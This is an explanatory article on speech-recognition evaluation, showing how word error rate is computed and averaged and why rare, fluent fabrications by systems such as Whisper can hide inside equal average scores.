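# How average error scores hide rare, severe fabrications in AI evaluation

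## How speech recognition is scored: word error rate

Automatic speech recognition (ASR) software turns recorded speech into text. It produces captions and meeting notes, and is now also used in settings where people act on the transcript. In *Addressing Auditing Pitfalls in Automatic Speech Recognition Technologies*, Mei, Choi and colleagues (2026) name healthcare, job interviews and court reporting as settings where a wrong transcript can do direct harm.

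Researchers, vendors and buyers mostly compare speech recognition systems by word error rate (WER), roughly the number of wrong words per hundred words spoken. WER is an average that counts every wrong word equally. A system can therefore score well even if, on a small share of recordings, it writes down sentences that nobody said.

An ASR system turns an audio file into a string of words. Testers compare that string with a reference transcript, a human-written text that the test treats as correct. They cut long recordings into utterances, stretches of audio that they score one at a time. The main English test of the Open ASR Leaderboard, a public ranking hosted by the AI company Hugging Face, uses pieces of at most about 30 seconds. *Open ASR Leaderboard* (Srivastav, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) explains that this is how much audio Whisper, OpenAI's widely used speech recognition model, takes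 in at once. Mei and colleagues instead treated everything a speaker said between two interviewer questions as one utterance.

The reference transcript depends on researchers' choices. Mei and colleagues worked with interviews of people who have aphasia, a language disorder caused by brain damage. They dropped the whole segment if its reference still contained an unintelligible word. That is reasonable, since they couldn't score a system on a word without knowing the correct answer, but it probably also removes some of the hardest speech from the test.

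### From two texts to a number

Output and reference often differ in length, so a scorer cannot simply compare them word by word from the left. One extra word near the start would put every later word out of step. The scorer looks instead for the smallest number of edits that turns the reference into the output. A substitution replaces a reference word with a different one, an insertion adds a word that the reference lacks, and a deletion leaves a reference word out. Then

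WER = (S + I + D) / N

where S, I and D are the numbers of substitutions, insertions and deletions, and N is the number of words in the reference.

Frieske and Shi (2024), in *Hallucinations in Neural Automatic Speech Recognition*, print a real case short enough to work by hand. The reference is "millimeter roughly one twenty fifth of an inch", eight words. The system's output was "miller made her roughly one twenty fifths of an inch", ten words. The scorer fills in a grid with the reference down the side and the output along the top. This is the corner of the grid that covers the first two reference words:

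| | (start) | miller | made | her | roughly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| millimeter | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| roughly | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |

Each cell holds the fewest edits that turn the first *i* reference words into the first *j* output words. The scorer gets it from three neighbours:

d(i, j) = min[ d(i−1, j) + 1, d(i, j−1) + 1, d(i−1, j−1) + c ]

The first option comes from the cell above and means a deletion. The second comes from the left and means an insertion. The third comes from the diagonal, where c is 0 if the two words match and 1 if they do not, which means a substitution. The bottom right cell holds 3, and tracing the path back from it gives one substitution ("millimeter" became one of the three new words) and two insertions (the other two).

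In the rest of the sentence, "one twenty" and "of an inch" match, and "fifths" for "fifth" is a second substitution. So S = 2, I = 2, D = 0, and WER is 4/8, or 50%. A person reading along would probably call this one misheard word and a mistaken plural.

The minimum number of edits is always unique, but sometimes different mixes of substitutions, insertions and deletions add up to it. Two substitutions, for example, can give the same total as an insertion plus a deletion, so the insertion count alone needs careful interpretation.

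A second example from Frieske and Shi has a two-word reference, "indeed ah". The output was "a ay indeed" followed by "ay" nine more times, twelve words in all. The best alignment matches "indeed", substitutes one "ay" for "ah" and leaves the other ten words as insertions. That makes eleven errors over two reference words, a WER of 550%.

WER can exceed 100%, so it isn't strictly the percentage of words a system got wrong. The alignment counts each reference word as at most one substitution or deletion, so those errors can't total more than N, but the number of insertions has no limit. An empty transcript scores exactly 100%, and Mei and colleagues gave that score to every file a service failed to transcribe. A system that returns nothing therefore scores better on an utterance than one that adds enough extra words to push its WER above 100%.

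WER also depends more on the amount of rambling than on its content. In a third case from Frieske and Shi, the reference is a twelve-word remark about a Captain Lake, and the output is a fluent 34-word passage about someone called Annabel. The two texts share no words, so WER is 34/12, or 283%, about half the score of the stuck "ay".

### Two ways to average

A test set has hundreds or thousands of utterances, and testers usually combine the results into one score in one of two ways. They can pool the utterances, dividing the total number of errors by the total number of reference words, or they can calculate a rate for each utterance and take the mean. For the "millimeter" and "indeed ah" utterances, pooling gives 15 errors over 10 words, or 150%, while the mean of their separate rates, 50% and 550%, is 300%.

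Pooling is equivalent to averaging the utterances' error rates, weighted by length in words. The pooled figure matches the plain mean when error rates are unrelated to length. The two differ when short utterances have higher error rates than long ones, because the plain mean gives a two-word utterance as much weight as a two-hundred-word one, while the pooled figure gives it almost none.

The gap between pooled WER and the mean of per-utterance rates can be large on real speech. Mei and colleagues computed both for six commercial services and found that the mean was higher by 4 to 9 percentage points. Whisper's pooled WER on aphasic speech was 14%, and its mean was 23%. For speakers without aphasia, the figures were 6% and 10%.

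Both figures are correct. The pooled rate measures how many words in a hundred need correcting, while the mean of rates measures the average error rate across recordings. But a reader who sees "14% WER" in one paper and "23% WER" in another could easily think they describe different systems, when they come from the same transcripts averaged differently.

### Cleaning the text first

Before counting errors, testers clean both texts, a step called text normalisation. Without it, "Hello," and "hello" would count as different words. The Open ASR Leaderboard closely follows the script that OpenAI published with Whisper. That script removes punctuation and filler words such as "um", lowercases the text, standardises spelling and turns "zero" into "0".

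Even these mechanical steps can go wrong. Mei and colleagues found that the Whisper script turned the spoken count "one two 3 4 12345" into "12 3 4 12345", which counts as four words even though the speaker said nine numbers. They added a step to separate the digits.

Stutters and false starts are harder to score because it is unclear what the correct text is. One speaker with aphasia in their data began "H- h- he he wanted to", continued with an "um" and an abandoned phrase, and finished with "having a ball". The verbatim transcript has 15 words. Removing the fillers, word fragments, and repeated words and phrases leaves "He wanted to, they were having a ball", which has 8. One wrong word gives an error rate of 6.7% against the long version and 12.5% against the short one.

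The services also differ in what they leave out. When Mei and colleagues collected their transcripts in October 2023, Amazon's service kept fillers and fragments, most of the others dropped them, and Whisper sometimes dropped repeated words too. A system therefore scores better when the reference transcript follows the same style as its output.

So they scored the same transcripts at five levels of cleaning. Rev AI had the worst WER of the six services on uncleaned aphasic speech, 78%, and the best, 20%, once the fillers were removed. Whisper and Amazon, whose scores were much closer, also switched order. The last column below gives the result of a statistical test comparing two systems on the same segments.

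| Cleaning (cumulative) | Whisper | Amazon | Significantly better |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57% | 58% | Whisper |
| Fillers removed | 26% | 25% | Amazon |
| Fragments removed | 25% | 24% | Neither |
| Repeated words removed | 24% | 24% | Neither |
| Repeated phrases removed | 23% | 24% | Whisper |

Mei and colleagues write that Whisper leads under minimal cleaning and Amazon leads under extensive cleaning. Their tables do not quite support that description. Amazon's significant lead appears when the cleaning removes only fillers, and Whisper is ahead again at the fullest cleaning. The order reverses in both accounts, though only by a point or two. I would conclude only that when two systems are that close, the cleaning script can determine which comes first.

 

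No level of transcript cleaning is neutral, either. All six people with aphasia who answered a question about this preferred the cleanest version because it came closest to what they had meant to say. But a speech therapist following a patient's recovery may need a transcript that keeps every stutter.

### Why the field keeps it

Researchers still use WER, despite these problems, because it is practical. Sharma, Baneras-Roux and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Human-Aligned Evaluation*, call it simple, interpretable and easy to compute, and it is the most widely adopted metric in the field. Once the reference exists, scoring requires no human grader and no second AI model whose mistakes would affect the score. Two laboratories with the same outputs, references and cleaning script will get the same number.

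WER also gives laboratories their easiest way to compare new results with earlier work. Mei and colleagues compared Whisper with Amazon using a test from a 1989 paper by Laurence Gillick and Stephen Cox, and LibriSpeech, a 2015 collection of audiobook recordings, is still a standard test set.

Word error rate doesn't account for meaning. In an example from Mei and colleagues, the outputs "metrics" and "the mets" both score 50% against the reference "the metrics", though only the first keeps the sense. The ranking of systems can also depend on whether errors are counted by word or by character. When Sharma and colleagues ran four systems on LibriSpeech, the one with the lowest word error rate (3.10%, against 3.28% for the runner-up) came second on character errors.

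### Leaderboards

Public rankings have made WER more prominent. On 27 March 2026 the Open ASR Leaderboard covered 86 systems from 26 organisations. According to Srivastav and colleagues, it ranks systems by the average of their WERs on each test set, lowest first. Cohere's Transcribe ranked first on short English recordings with 5.42%, and the tenth system, from NVIDIA, had 6.05%, a difference of about six errors per thousand words.

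This adds another layer of averaging, in which each test set has the same weight whatever its size. In the March version, three hours of TED talks counted as much as a hundred hours of financial meetings. One bad test set can dominate the average. A June 2026 entry on the *Open Danish ASR Leaderboard* gives a small version of Whisper an average WER of 122.14% over five test sets, with 276.28% on one and below 100% on the other four.

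The ranking also depends on the recordings. ElevenLabs' Scribe v2 was seventh on short English audio but first on long recordings, with an error rate of 7.32% against 9.73% for Cohere's system. On a different ranking, the AA-WER Index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, the best score in September 2026 was 1.7%. It went to a model from the Chinese company StepFun, whose previous model had scored 4.7%. 24/7 Wall St.'s *StepFun's StepAudio 3 ASR takes the top non-streaming speech-to-text spot* (2026) reported that the company had "nearly tripled its accuracy". In fact, errors fell by almost two thirds, and the share of correct words can have risen by only a few percentage points. A score of 1.7% on one index is also not necessarily better than 5.42% on another, because each uses its own mix of recordings.

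Developers have an incentive to tune their models to a ranking this visible. In May, Hugging Face's *Adding Benchmaxxer Repellant to the Open ASR Leaderboard* (2026) announced test recordings that developers cannot see, with scripted and conversational speech in several accents. The leaderboard gives no scores for individual private sets, so that nobody can tune a model to one of them. The default ranking still excludes these recordings unless users switch them on. The leaderboard added Egyptian and Nigerian English in November, as Bezzam (2026) reported in *Egyptian and Nigerian English join the Open ASR Leaderboard*.

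Since 2 December 2026, the leaderboard has shown a second score beside WER for one new test set of 300 workplace recordings. The score is the share of critical values, such as phone numbers, file paths and commands, that a language model judges a reader could recover from the transcript. Zhong and Bezzam (2026), in *Voice Code Bench joins the Open ASR Leaderboard*, report that Whisper large-v3 and NVIDIA's Parakeet TDT 0.6B v3 both had a WER near 10% on these recordings, but Whisper preserved 87.31% of the values and Parakeet 78.81%. Parakeet had been more than a point ahead of Whisper in the March ranking by average WER.

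## What counts as a fabrication

A fabrication is output content with no basis in the input, such as a sentence in a transcript that nobody said. Researchers usually call it a "hallucination". They agree on clear cases like this one but disagree about borderline ones, so two studies of the same transcripts could report quite different fabrication rates.

### Competing definitions

Frieske and Shi define hallucinations as transcriptions "semantically unrelated to the source utterance, yet still fluent and coherent". To find them automatically, they set three thresholds. An output counts if its WER is above 30%, its cosine similarity to the reference is below 0.2 and its perplexity is below 200. Cosine similarity compares two lists of numbers, o and r, that represent the output and the reference:

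cos(o, r) = (o · r) / (‖o‖ ‖r‖)

Semantic similarity is close to 1 for texts with related meanings and close to 0 for unrelated ones. Perplexity measures fluency. If a language model assigns probability P to a text of n words, the text's perplexity is (1/P)^(1/n), so ordinary sentences score low and jumbled words score high.

Koenecke, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Careless Whisper*, looked for whole phrases or sentences that "did not exist in any form in the underlying audio". They searched only transcripts that were longer than the reference transcript and that changed by several words when they transcribed the same recording again.

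*HALAS* (Barański, Jasiński and colleagues, 2026) defines fabrications by sound. It is a dataset of transcripts of company earnings calls, in which annotators were told to mark any output, or fragment of one, with "no phonetic correspondence with the content of the audio signal". Even a single word can qualify. The annotators worked from the recording and ignored the reference transcript.

*Lost in Transcription, Found in Distribution Shift* (Atwany, Waheed and colleagues, 2025) uses an LLM judge, a large language model prompted to classify another system's output. The judge compares the output with the reference transcript, without access to the audio. The paper's description of a hallucination covers departures from the speech in sound or meaning.

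Two outputs show how much these definitions differ. In Koenecke and colleagues' data, a speaker said "pick the bread and peanut butter", and Whisper returned "Take the bread and add butter", followed by "In a large mixing bowl, combine the softened butter." In a medical dialogue that Atwany and colleagues used, the speaker said "probably i i had asthma", and Meta's SeamlessM4T returned "What about Erasmus?"

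| Definition | The mixing-bowl sentence | "What about Erasmus?" |
|---|---|---|
| Fluent text unrelated in meaning | Probably not | Yes as worded, no by the thresholds |
| Whole phrases absent from the audio | Yes | No, because the output is shorter than the speech |
| No phonetic correspondence | Yes | Probably not |
| LLM judge, sound or meaning | Probably | Yes |

Nothing on the recording sounds like the mixing-bowl sentence. But the output as a whole is about bread and butter, so its cosine similarity to the reference would probably stay above 0.2. "Erasmus" sounds somewhat like "asthma" but has an unrelated meaning.

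Thresholds can also miss cases that fit the definition behind them. Whisper transcribed the words "ripped ocean jumper" as "Thank you.", which is fluent and unrelated to the speech, but the Frieske and Shi thresholds did not flag it. Atwany and colleagues report an agreement score of 0.71 between two human annotators, 0.60 between a human and their LLM judge, and 0.00 between a human and the thresholds. They call these raw scores, but a raw score of zero would mean disagreement on every sample, and their own examples include a case of agreement. The scores are probably corrected for chance, in which case the thresholds agreed with the human no more often than chance would predict.

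Recordings without speech avoid most of these disputes because the correct transcript is empty. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) therefore treats any text as hallucinated. (WER is undefined here because it divides by the number of words in the reference, which is zero.) Researchers must still decide what counts as text. In *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination*, Zolkepli (2026) ran Whisper large-v3 on 42 clips of room tone. It produced words on 61.9% of the clips and at least a full stop on all of them.

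### Mishearing, looping, omission and the wrong language

A mishearing has a basis in the audio, such as "this guy" for "the sky", an example from Barański, Jasiński and colleagues (2025) in *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio*. The line between a mishearing and a fabrication isn't always that clear. In *The Anatomy of an ASR Hallucination*, Sayed, Singh and colleagues (2026) told an LLM judge to count an output as a hallucination only if it was fluent and substantially off topic. One speaker had mentioned things about birds "that still look like a dinosaur", and the system wrote "other things about her that look like a diamond sword". The judge classified this as a hallucination, but someone listening to the recording might well call it a mishearing, because "diamond sword" sounds much like "dinosaur".

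Looping is the repetition of a word or phrase, as in "Welcome to the New York City City of New York City of New York". Barański and colleagues, in their 2025 work on non-speech audio, classify it as a kind of hallucination, while Frieske and Shi call it oscillation and keep it separate from hallucination. The HALAS annotators had one tag for loops of words someone had spoken and another for loops of words no one had. That distinction seems the most sensible, since extra copies of a spoken phrase misstate how often the speaker said it but don't invent the phrase itself.

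An omission leaves out speech without adding content, so it isn't a fabrication in the ordinary sense. Some researchers do count large omissions as hallucinations. *Likelihood-Constrained Acoustic Reranking for Training-Free Hallucination Mitigation in LLM-Based ASR* (2026) does so when most of the spoken content is lost, and treats smaller omissions as ordinary errors. A system can also omit and fabricate in the same place. In a recording studied by Koenecke and colleagues, a man gave the size of his deck and added, "And roof it was over it." Whisper left out the remark about the roof and wrote "it most clearly sees my suburb Caterham Avenue Chicago Lookout".

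The same paper also counts unrequested translation, although a faithful translation has a basis in the audio. Output in an unexpected language can even be correct. Koenecke and colleagues set Whisper to English and got Ukrainian text for one speaker, who had spoken Ukrainian. Another speaker's recording produced Chinese text that repeated a phrase over and over and ended with "thanks for watching". The researchers left such cases out of their count because separating correct output from invented output would have taken too much extra work.

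### Fabrication and severity

Whether words have a basis in the audio is one question, and how much harm they would do if a reader relied on them is another. Each combination of answers is possible:

| | Severe | Minor |
|---|---|---|
| **Fabrication** | "The others sat next to her and fondled her", added to a story about a cat in a tree | "Thank you", on a recording with no speech |
| **Mishearing** | "isn't bleeding" for "is bleeding" | "pay tribute" for "paid tribute" |

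The bleeding example is hypothetical, and the others are real outputs. A count of fabrications would give the invented sexual assault the same weight as the invented "thank you" and would miss the bleeding error.

Definitions based on meaning tend to mix the question of whether an error is a fabrication with the question of how severe it is. *Detecting Hallucinations in SpeechLLMs at Inference Time Using Attention Maps* (2026), for example, labels hallucinations by combining WER with a score for semantic divergence. The more an error changes the meaning, the more likely it is to be labelled a hallucination, even if the speaker's pronunciation fully explains it. A harmless fabrication may go unlabelled because it barely changes the meaning. For HALAS, Barański and colleagues separated the two questions by having people mark the fabrications by ear and then having a language model grade each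 one as minor, moderate or severe.

Severity also depends on where the words appear. Koenecke and colleagues classify even "Thank you for watching!" as a harm of false authority, because it makes the speaker sound like a video presenter. "Yes" and "okay" are among the most common fabrications in HALAS. They are probably harmless in the middle of an earnings call, but an invented "yes" after a police officer's question could read as a confession.

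### What a reader can catch

A reader can tell that something went wrong in a garbled transcript. Koenecke and colleagues point out that anyone who sees "orchestra violence" can work out that the speaker said "orchestra violins". A fluent invented sentence shows no sign of error, and a reader without the recording cannot check it.

The closest experiments support this, though none of them used fabricated speech. In *Are Some Speech Recognition Errors Easier to Detect than Others?* (Shi and Zhou, 2007), ten people searched eight paragraphs of output from IBM dictation software for 140 errors and found a little under three quarters of them. All ten spotted "summary" in "summary will have to make my travel arrangement". Eight of the ten missed "transaction" in "I'm particularly interested in signal transaction", where the wrong word fits the grammar. Overall, errors with no grammatical link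 to the rest of the sentence were easier to find than errors with one such link. Wrong words were harder to find when they were the same part of speech as the original word. Errors were also harder to find when they were next to other errors. This suggests that invented phrases may be hard to find too, although the adjacent errors from this old software probably didn't form fluent sentences.

Shafto (2015), in *Proofreading in Young and Older Adults*, planted errors in printed passages and asked 48 people to correct them. They corrected 76% of the spelling errors, 63% of the grammar errors and 39% of the errors of meaning, such as "moon" for "sun". These readers knew they were looking for mistakes, and the context often showed that a word was wrong. Invented sentences need not contradict anything around them, so someone reading a transcript without looking for errors may well notice fewer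 than 39% of them.

Readers also keep trusting a system that makes fluent errors. In *Fluency Over Adequacy*, Martindale and Carpuat (2018) showed 89 people a series of machine translations and asked after each one how much they trusted the system. A clumsy translation cut average trust from 3.50 to 2.31. A fluent but misleading one did not significantly change trust compared with a good translation, even though readers then saw a human translation of the same passage. The study used only one example of each kind, and some readers may not have noticed that the two versions disagreed.

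Readers who know the facts can be better at catching fabrications. In *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation*, an AI-drafted hospital note recorded a splint and a dressing that nobody had applied. Five of the six physicians who worked from the draft removed the fabrication, and the least experienced one left it in. This is a single case, but it suggests that fluent writing is most dangerous when the reader has no independent knowledge of what happened.

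### Why speech recognisers fabricate

Whisper has two parts. An encoder turns the audio into lists of numbers, and a decoder writes the transcript one piece at a time, choosing each piece according to

P(next piece | audio, text so far)

Clear audio largely determines the next piece of text. When the audio is silent or noisy, it carries little information about the words, so the probability of the next piece moves towards P(next piece | text so far), which is what an ordinary language model computes. The result is a plausible continuation of the text. Zolkepli adds that the decoder has no way to write silence; it can only stop, which it does badly.

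The text that Whisper produces when there is no speech fits this account. Barański and colleagues (2025) ran Whisper large-v3 on 301,317 sound files with no speech and got words from 40.3%. "Thank you" made up about a quarter of these outputs and "thanks for watching" another tenth. When they cut or extended a sound, Whisper usually produced different text, so the sound alone did not determine the text. Long pauses within speech seem to have a similar effect, as Koenecke and colleagues found in their interviews.

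The stock phrases also suggest that the training data contributes to fabrication. One of them, "subtitles by the amara org community", is a credit line from video captions that a speaker would rarely say aloud. If a caption contains words missing from its audio, training on the pair teaches the model to write words that the audio doesn't support. Frieske and Shi tested this by pairing some training audio with the wrong text, and the resulting model fabricated more when they added noise to its input.

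If the text-generating decoder causes fabrications, systems without one should fabricate less. Atwany and colleagues found the lowest fabrication rates relative to WER in two encoder-only models, which convert audio to text without such a decoder. But losing information from the audio isn't enough to make a system produce a fluent sentence. Sayed and colleagues bypassed the last block of the encoder in two NVIDIA systems, and in one of them also altered the part that tracks the text so far. When the damage was severe, the outputs were mostly fragments and loops, and the LLM judge classified none of the 354 outputs it reviewed as fluent fabrications. Neither system has a decoder like Whisper's, so the same damage might affect Whisper differently.

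Training can reduce fabrication, but it can also cause omissions. According to Zolkepli, developers often train new models on Whisper's transcripts after filtering out its fabrications, which leaves almost no training clips whose correct transcript is empty. One Malay version of Whisper was trained on data that included non-speech clips. It produced words on 16.7% of the silent clips, compared with 61.9% for Whisper large-v3, but it recovered only 41.1% of the spoken phrases, compared with 69.8%. Zolkepli then trained Whisper on non-speech clips together with synthetic recordings of the stock phrases, so the training data included both clips where "thank you for watching" would be a fabrication and clips where it was actually spoken. The best version produced words on 2.4% of the silent clips and recovered 82.7% of the spoken phrases. It still produced words on 47.8% of real recordings without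 a voice.

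## Why an average error rate can hide rare fabrications

Fabrications raise word error rate because invented words usually count as insertions. But if a system fabricates on one recording in a hundred, the rate is calculated over all hundred, so the rise is usually small. Slightly fewer errors on the other recordings can cancel it out.

### How much fabrications add

Suppose a test has M utterances and N reference words, so that the average utterance has L = N/M words. A share p of the utterances contain a fabrication, and each fabrication inserts k words on average. The fabrications then add pMk errors, and pooled WER rises by

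ΔWER = pMk / N = pk / L

Two audits of Whisper give realistic values for p and L. Both used interviews from AphasiaBank, an archive of recordings of people with and without aphasia. The value of k is assumed to be twelve words, roughly one sentence.

Koenecke and colleagues found fabrications in 187 of 13,140 short segments, which averaged about 14.4 words:

ΔWER = (187 / 13,140) × 12 / 14.4 ≈ 1.2 percentage points

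Mei and colleagues confirmed 56 cases in 6,185 longer segments, which held about 301,500 words in total, or 48.8 per segment:

ΔWER = (56 / 6,185) × 12 / 48.8 ≈ 0.2 percentage points

The share of segments affected differs by less than a factor of two (1.4% against 0.9%), so most of the gap between 1.2 and 0.2 comes from segment length. A rate such as "one recording in a hundred" is hard to interpret without knowing how long the recordings are. The two counts equal about one fabrication per 1,000 words spoken and one per 5,400.

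Neither count is exact. The 187 includes every segment with a fabrication in at least one of Koenecke and colleagues' two runs. The runs produced 312 affected transcripts, an average of 156 per run, and using that average lowers the addition to 1.0 point. Both teams also probably missed some cases, which would make their counts too low. Koenecke and colleagues' search could not find a fabrication that was identical in both runs, and Mei and colleagues checked by hand only the 1,198 files with the most extreme scores on a set of automatic metrics.

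Twelve words is also a generous guess. The commonest fabrications that Barański and colleagues collected are one or two words long, such as "you" and "thank you". The examples that Koenecke and colleagues print run from three words to more than fifty. The addition grows in proportion to the assumed length:

| Words per fabrication | Short segments | Long segments |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.2 points | 0.04 points |
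| 12 | 1.2 points | 0.2 points |
| 50 | 4.9 points | 0.9 points |

### How two systems reach the same score

The six commercial services that Mei and colleagues tested had pooled WERs of 12% to 17% for speakers with aphasia and 6% to 9% for other speakers. An extra 0.2 points, or even 1.2, is hard to notice among gaps of that size.

Suppose two systems transcribe those 301,500 words and each makes 27,500 errors, a WER of 9.1%. System A makes only ordinary errors, such as misheard and dropped words. System B's errors include 56 fabrications of twelve words each, 672 words in all. B still ties with A because it makes 672 fewer ordinary errors, which is about 2.4% fewer than A makes, or one fewer for every 450 words spoken.

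Koenecke and colleagues concede that fabrications make WER worse by definition. On short segments, an increase of 1.2 points is almost twice the gap between the first and tenth systems on the Open ASR Leaderboard in March. A developer who eliminated fabrications could gain several places, so WER gives some incentive to remove them. But removing a twelve-word fabrication improves WER only as much as fixing twelve misheard words, which may be easier.

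The insertion rate alone doesn't separate fabrications from other inserted words, such as extra repetitions of a stutter. On aphasic speech, Mei and colleagues report an insertion rate of 5% for Whisper and also for Rev AI, Amazon and Microsoft, but they found no fabrications from the other three systems. *Evaluating Speech-to-Text Systems with PennSound* (2025), a comparison on an archive of poetry recordings, reports a WER of 9.5% for Whisper, of which insertions made up 1.3 points. Purely inserted fabrications could have contributed anywhere from zero to 1.3 points.

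### From equal scores to unequal harm

The argument against reading WER as a measure of safety has four premises and a conclusion:

1. WER counts every wrong word equally.
2. Fabrications are rare, so they add little to WER.
3. The harm an error does is not proportional to the number of wrong words.
4. Readers often fail to notice fabrications, so nobody corrects them.
5. Therefore, equal WERs do not show that two systems are equally safe.

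The error rate formula counts every error equally, regardless of how serious it is. *A linguistic evaluation of transcription errors* (2026) gives three short transcripts with different errors that all score 25%. Errors still count equally when the utterances are pooled, although some other ways of averaging weight them differently.

How rare fabrications are depends on the audio. In tests by Atwany and colleagues, an LLM judge found fabrications in 0.3% of Whisper large-v3's transcripts of LibriSpeech audiobooks and 10.1% of its transcripts of meetings. Word error rate (WER) also rose, from 2.2% to 23.4%. When fabrications are that common, a buyer who looks only at WER will at least see that something is wrong. But WER tracks fabrication only loosely. The same model had a WER of 19.2% and a fabrication rate of 4.5% on medical dialogues, compared with 18.8% and 15.4% on US Supreme Court recordings.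 *AURA* (2026), which proposes a way to reduce fabrication, treats WER on speech as an indirect test because it does not identify which words the system invented.

There is good evidence that word error rate (WER) reflects the length of a fabrication rather than its harm. One Whisper transcript of the Cinderella story gained a fifteen-word repeat of her arrival at the ball, which changed nothing in the story. Another gained the words "That's my daughter", which invented a family relationship. WER counts the harmless repeat as five times the error. In the severity grades that Barański and colleagues collected, more than a quarter of fabrications were severe even for the systems with mostly trivial insertions, and moderate ones were the least common. They also found fabrications in utterances with a WER as low as 6.25%, equivalent to one wrong word in sixteen. *Evaluation of Automatic Speech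 Recognition Using Generative Large Language Models* (2026) cites earlier work in which WER correlated poorly with people's perception of transcript quality.

The premise about readers has the least direct support. None of the proofreading and translation experiments used invented speech. Koenecke and colleagues argue that an invented quotation can permanently change a reader's impression of the speaker, but they did not test this on readers. Some fabrications are also easy to catch, such as a web address added to the end of an interviewee's fairy tale.

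These weaknesses don't undermine the conclusion, which is only that the tie leaves open which system is more dangerous. The system with fabrications isn't necessarily the more dangerous one, because System A might have turned "is bleeding" into "isn't bleeding" while B got it right.

Two systems can have the same word error rate but make different errors, whether or not fabrications are rare. Such ties should be common, though, because fabrications are rare and often add only a fraction of a point to the rate. A system that fabricates can therefore match one that doesn't by making slightly fewer errors of other kinds. If fabrications added ten points, it would have to make far fewer, and few systems would.

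### When WER does track harm

An average error rate is the right measure if every wrong word does equal harm. For an editor who listens to each recording and corrects the whole transcript, the harm is the time spent on corrections, which grows roughly with the number of errors. Deleting twelve invented words in a row may take less time than fixing twelve scattered mistakes. WER is therefore a sensible measure for this editor, though it probably overstates the work that fabrications add.

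The general condition follows from a simple identity. Let c be the average harm per wrong word in a system's output, and assume that the harms of separate errors add up. Then

expected harm per word spoken = WER × c

Pooled WER is therefore proportional to expected harm exactly when c is the same for every system being compared. This is true if all errors are equally harmful, or if some errors are much worse than others but every system makes the same mix of them.

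If c differs, WER can still put two systems in the right order. When system A has the lower WER, it also does less expected harm as long as

c(A) / c(B) < WER(B) / WER(A)

A system with a WER of 5% is safer than one with 10% unless its average error is at least twice as harmful. The first and tenth systems on the March leaderboard have WERs of 5.42% and 6.05%, so the tenth is safer if the first system's errors are 12% more harmful on average. When two systems have the same WER, the one with less harm per error is safer.

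Fabrications can raise c quickly, as the example of systems A and B shows. Suppose an ordinary wrong word does one unit of harm and a fabrication does h units in total. A then does 27,500 units of harm, and B does 26,828 + 56h. These are equal only if h = 12, so treating the systems as equally safe because their WERs are equal assumes that an invented twelve-word sentence does as much harm as twelve ordinary errors. With the same WER, B does about 12% more harm than A if h = 70, and about twice as much if h = 500.

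WER's flaw is that it averages wrong words instead of harm. An average of harm would double in that last case. But a buyer who would accept more harm overall to avoid the very worst outcomes needs something other than an average, such as a tail measure, which describes only the worst results.

How well real systems meet the condition seems to depend on how similar they are. *Anatomy of Industrial Scale Multilingual ASR* (2024), a paper from the transcription company AssemblyAI, a competitor of OpenAI, repeats anecdotal reports that Whisper large-v3 fabricates more than its predecessors despite a much lower WER. Later measurements suggest otherwise. Atwany and colleagues tested large-v3 and large-v2 on thirteen sets of recordings, and large-v3 had a lower WER and an equal or lower fabrication rate on all of them. On the difficult earnings-call clips that Barański and colleagues selected, large-v3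 had a fabrication rate of 23.8%, compared with 43.8% for large-v2. For these two closely related models, WER was a good indicator of which one fabricates less.

*Equal CER, Unequal Damage* (Nguyen and Zang, 2026) found a similar result for software that reads text from images. It studied the character error rate (CER), which counts wrong characters the way WER counts wrong words. Readers rated whole transcriptions by how well they could notice and repair the errors. After standard cleaning, the rank correlation between plain CER and these ratings was 0.93 in English, 0.90 in Vietnamese and 0.76 in Chinese. Weighting errors by severity did not improve the correlation, probably because the transcriptions varied so much in their number of errors that the number affected the ratings more than the mix of mild and severe errors did.

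When two systems make the same number of errors, any difference in severity comes from the kinds of errors they make. Nguyen and Zang found that older software tends to make errors like "bv" for "by", while general vision-language models more often write a real but wrong word, such as "has" for "had". When both kinds of software made the same number of errors on a line, a language model judged the vision-language models' errors to be more severe in Chinese and Vietnamese, but less severe in English, French and Spanish. These judgments concern how recoverable the text is, not downstream harm, but they suggest that the more fluent system does not always make the worse errors.

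### Other ways to average

Averaging per-utterance rates can make fabrications more visible. A twelve-word insertion adds 400 percentage points to the WER of a three-word utterance. In a test of 6,185 segments, that one case raises the mean by 0.065 points but the pooled rate by only 0.004. All 56 cases would add about 2.2 points to the mean if they fell in five-word utterances, but only 0.1 if they fell in hundred-word utterances.

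In the figures from Mei and colleagues, Whisper's pooled WER on aphasic speech is one point worse than Chirp's, Google's model (14% against 13%), and its mean WER is two points worse (23% against 21%). Fabrications in short segments would make the gap wider in the mean than in the pooled figure, but so would any other errors concentrated in those segments.

Some researchers deliberately remove this sensitivity by capping each utterance's WER at 100%. *The Interspeech 2025 Speech Accessibility Project Challenge* (2025) describes a speech recognition competition that did this, and *Benchmarking Commercial Speech Recognition and Multimodal Large Language Models on Dysarthric Speech* (2025) uses the same cap for speech affected by poor muscle control. Suppose a system transcribes a three-word utterance perfectly and then adds twelve invented words. With the cap, the WER is 100%, the same as for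 a blank transcript, and nine of the twelve invented words do not affect the score.

The cap prevents one output stuck in a loop from outweighing improvements on thousands of recordings. *When Audio-Language Models Fail to Leverage Multimodal Context for Dysarthric Speech Recognition* (2026) points out that the length of such an output depends on the maximum the software allows, which has little to do with transcription quality. The study also reports the uncapped WER and the share of utterances with a WER above 100%, so readers can see what the cap removed.

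*Roadmap towards Superhuman Speech Understanding using Large Language Models* (2024) presents a benchmark that excludes utterances with a word error rate (WER) above 100% from the average and reports the share that remain as a separate figure. Under this rule, a fabrication can improve the average. If a system gets 80% of the words in an utterance wrong and then adds an invented sentence long enough to push the WER above 100%, the utterance no longer counts toward the average.

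Another option is match error rate, which *WER is Unaware* (2025) describes as a bounded version of WER. It adds the number of correctly matched words to the errors in the denominator:

MER = (S + I + D) / (S + I + D + matches)

The three-word utterance with twelve invented words scores 12/15, or 80%, so it beats a blank transcript, which still scores 100%.

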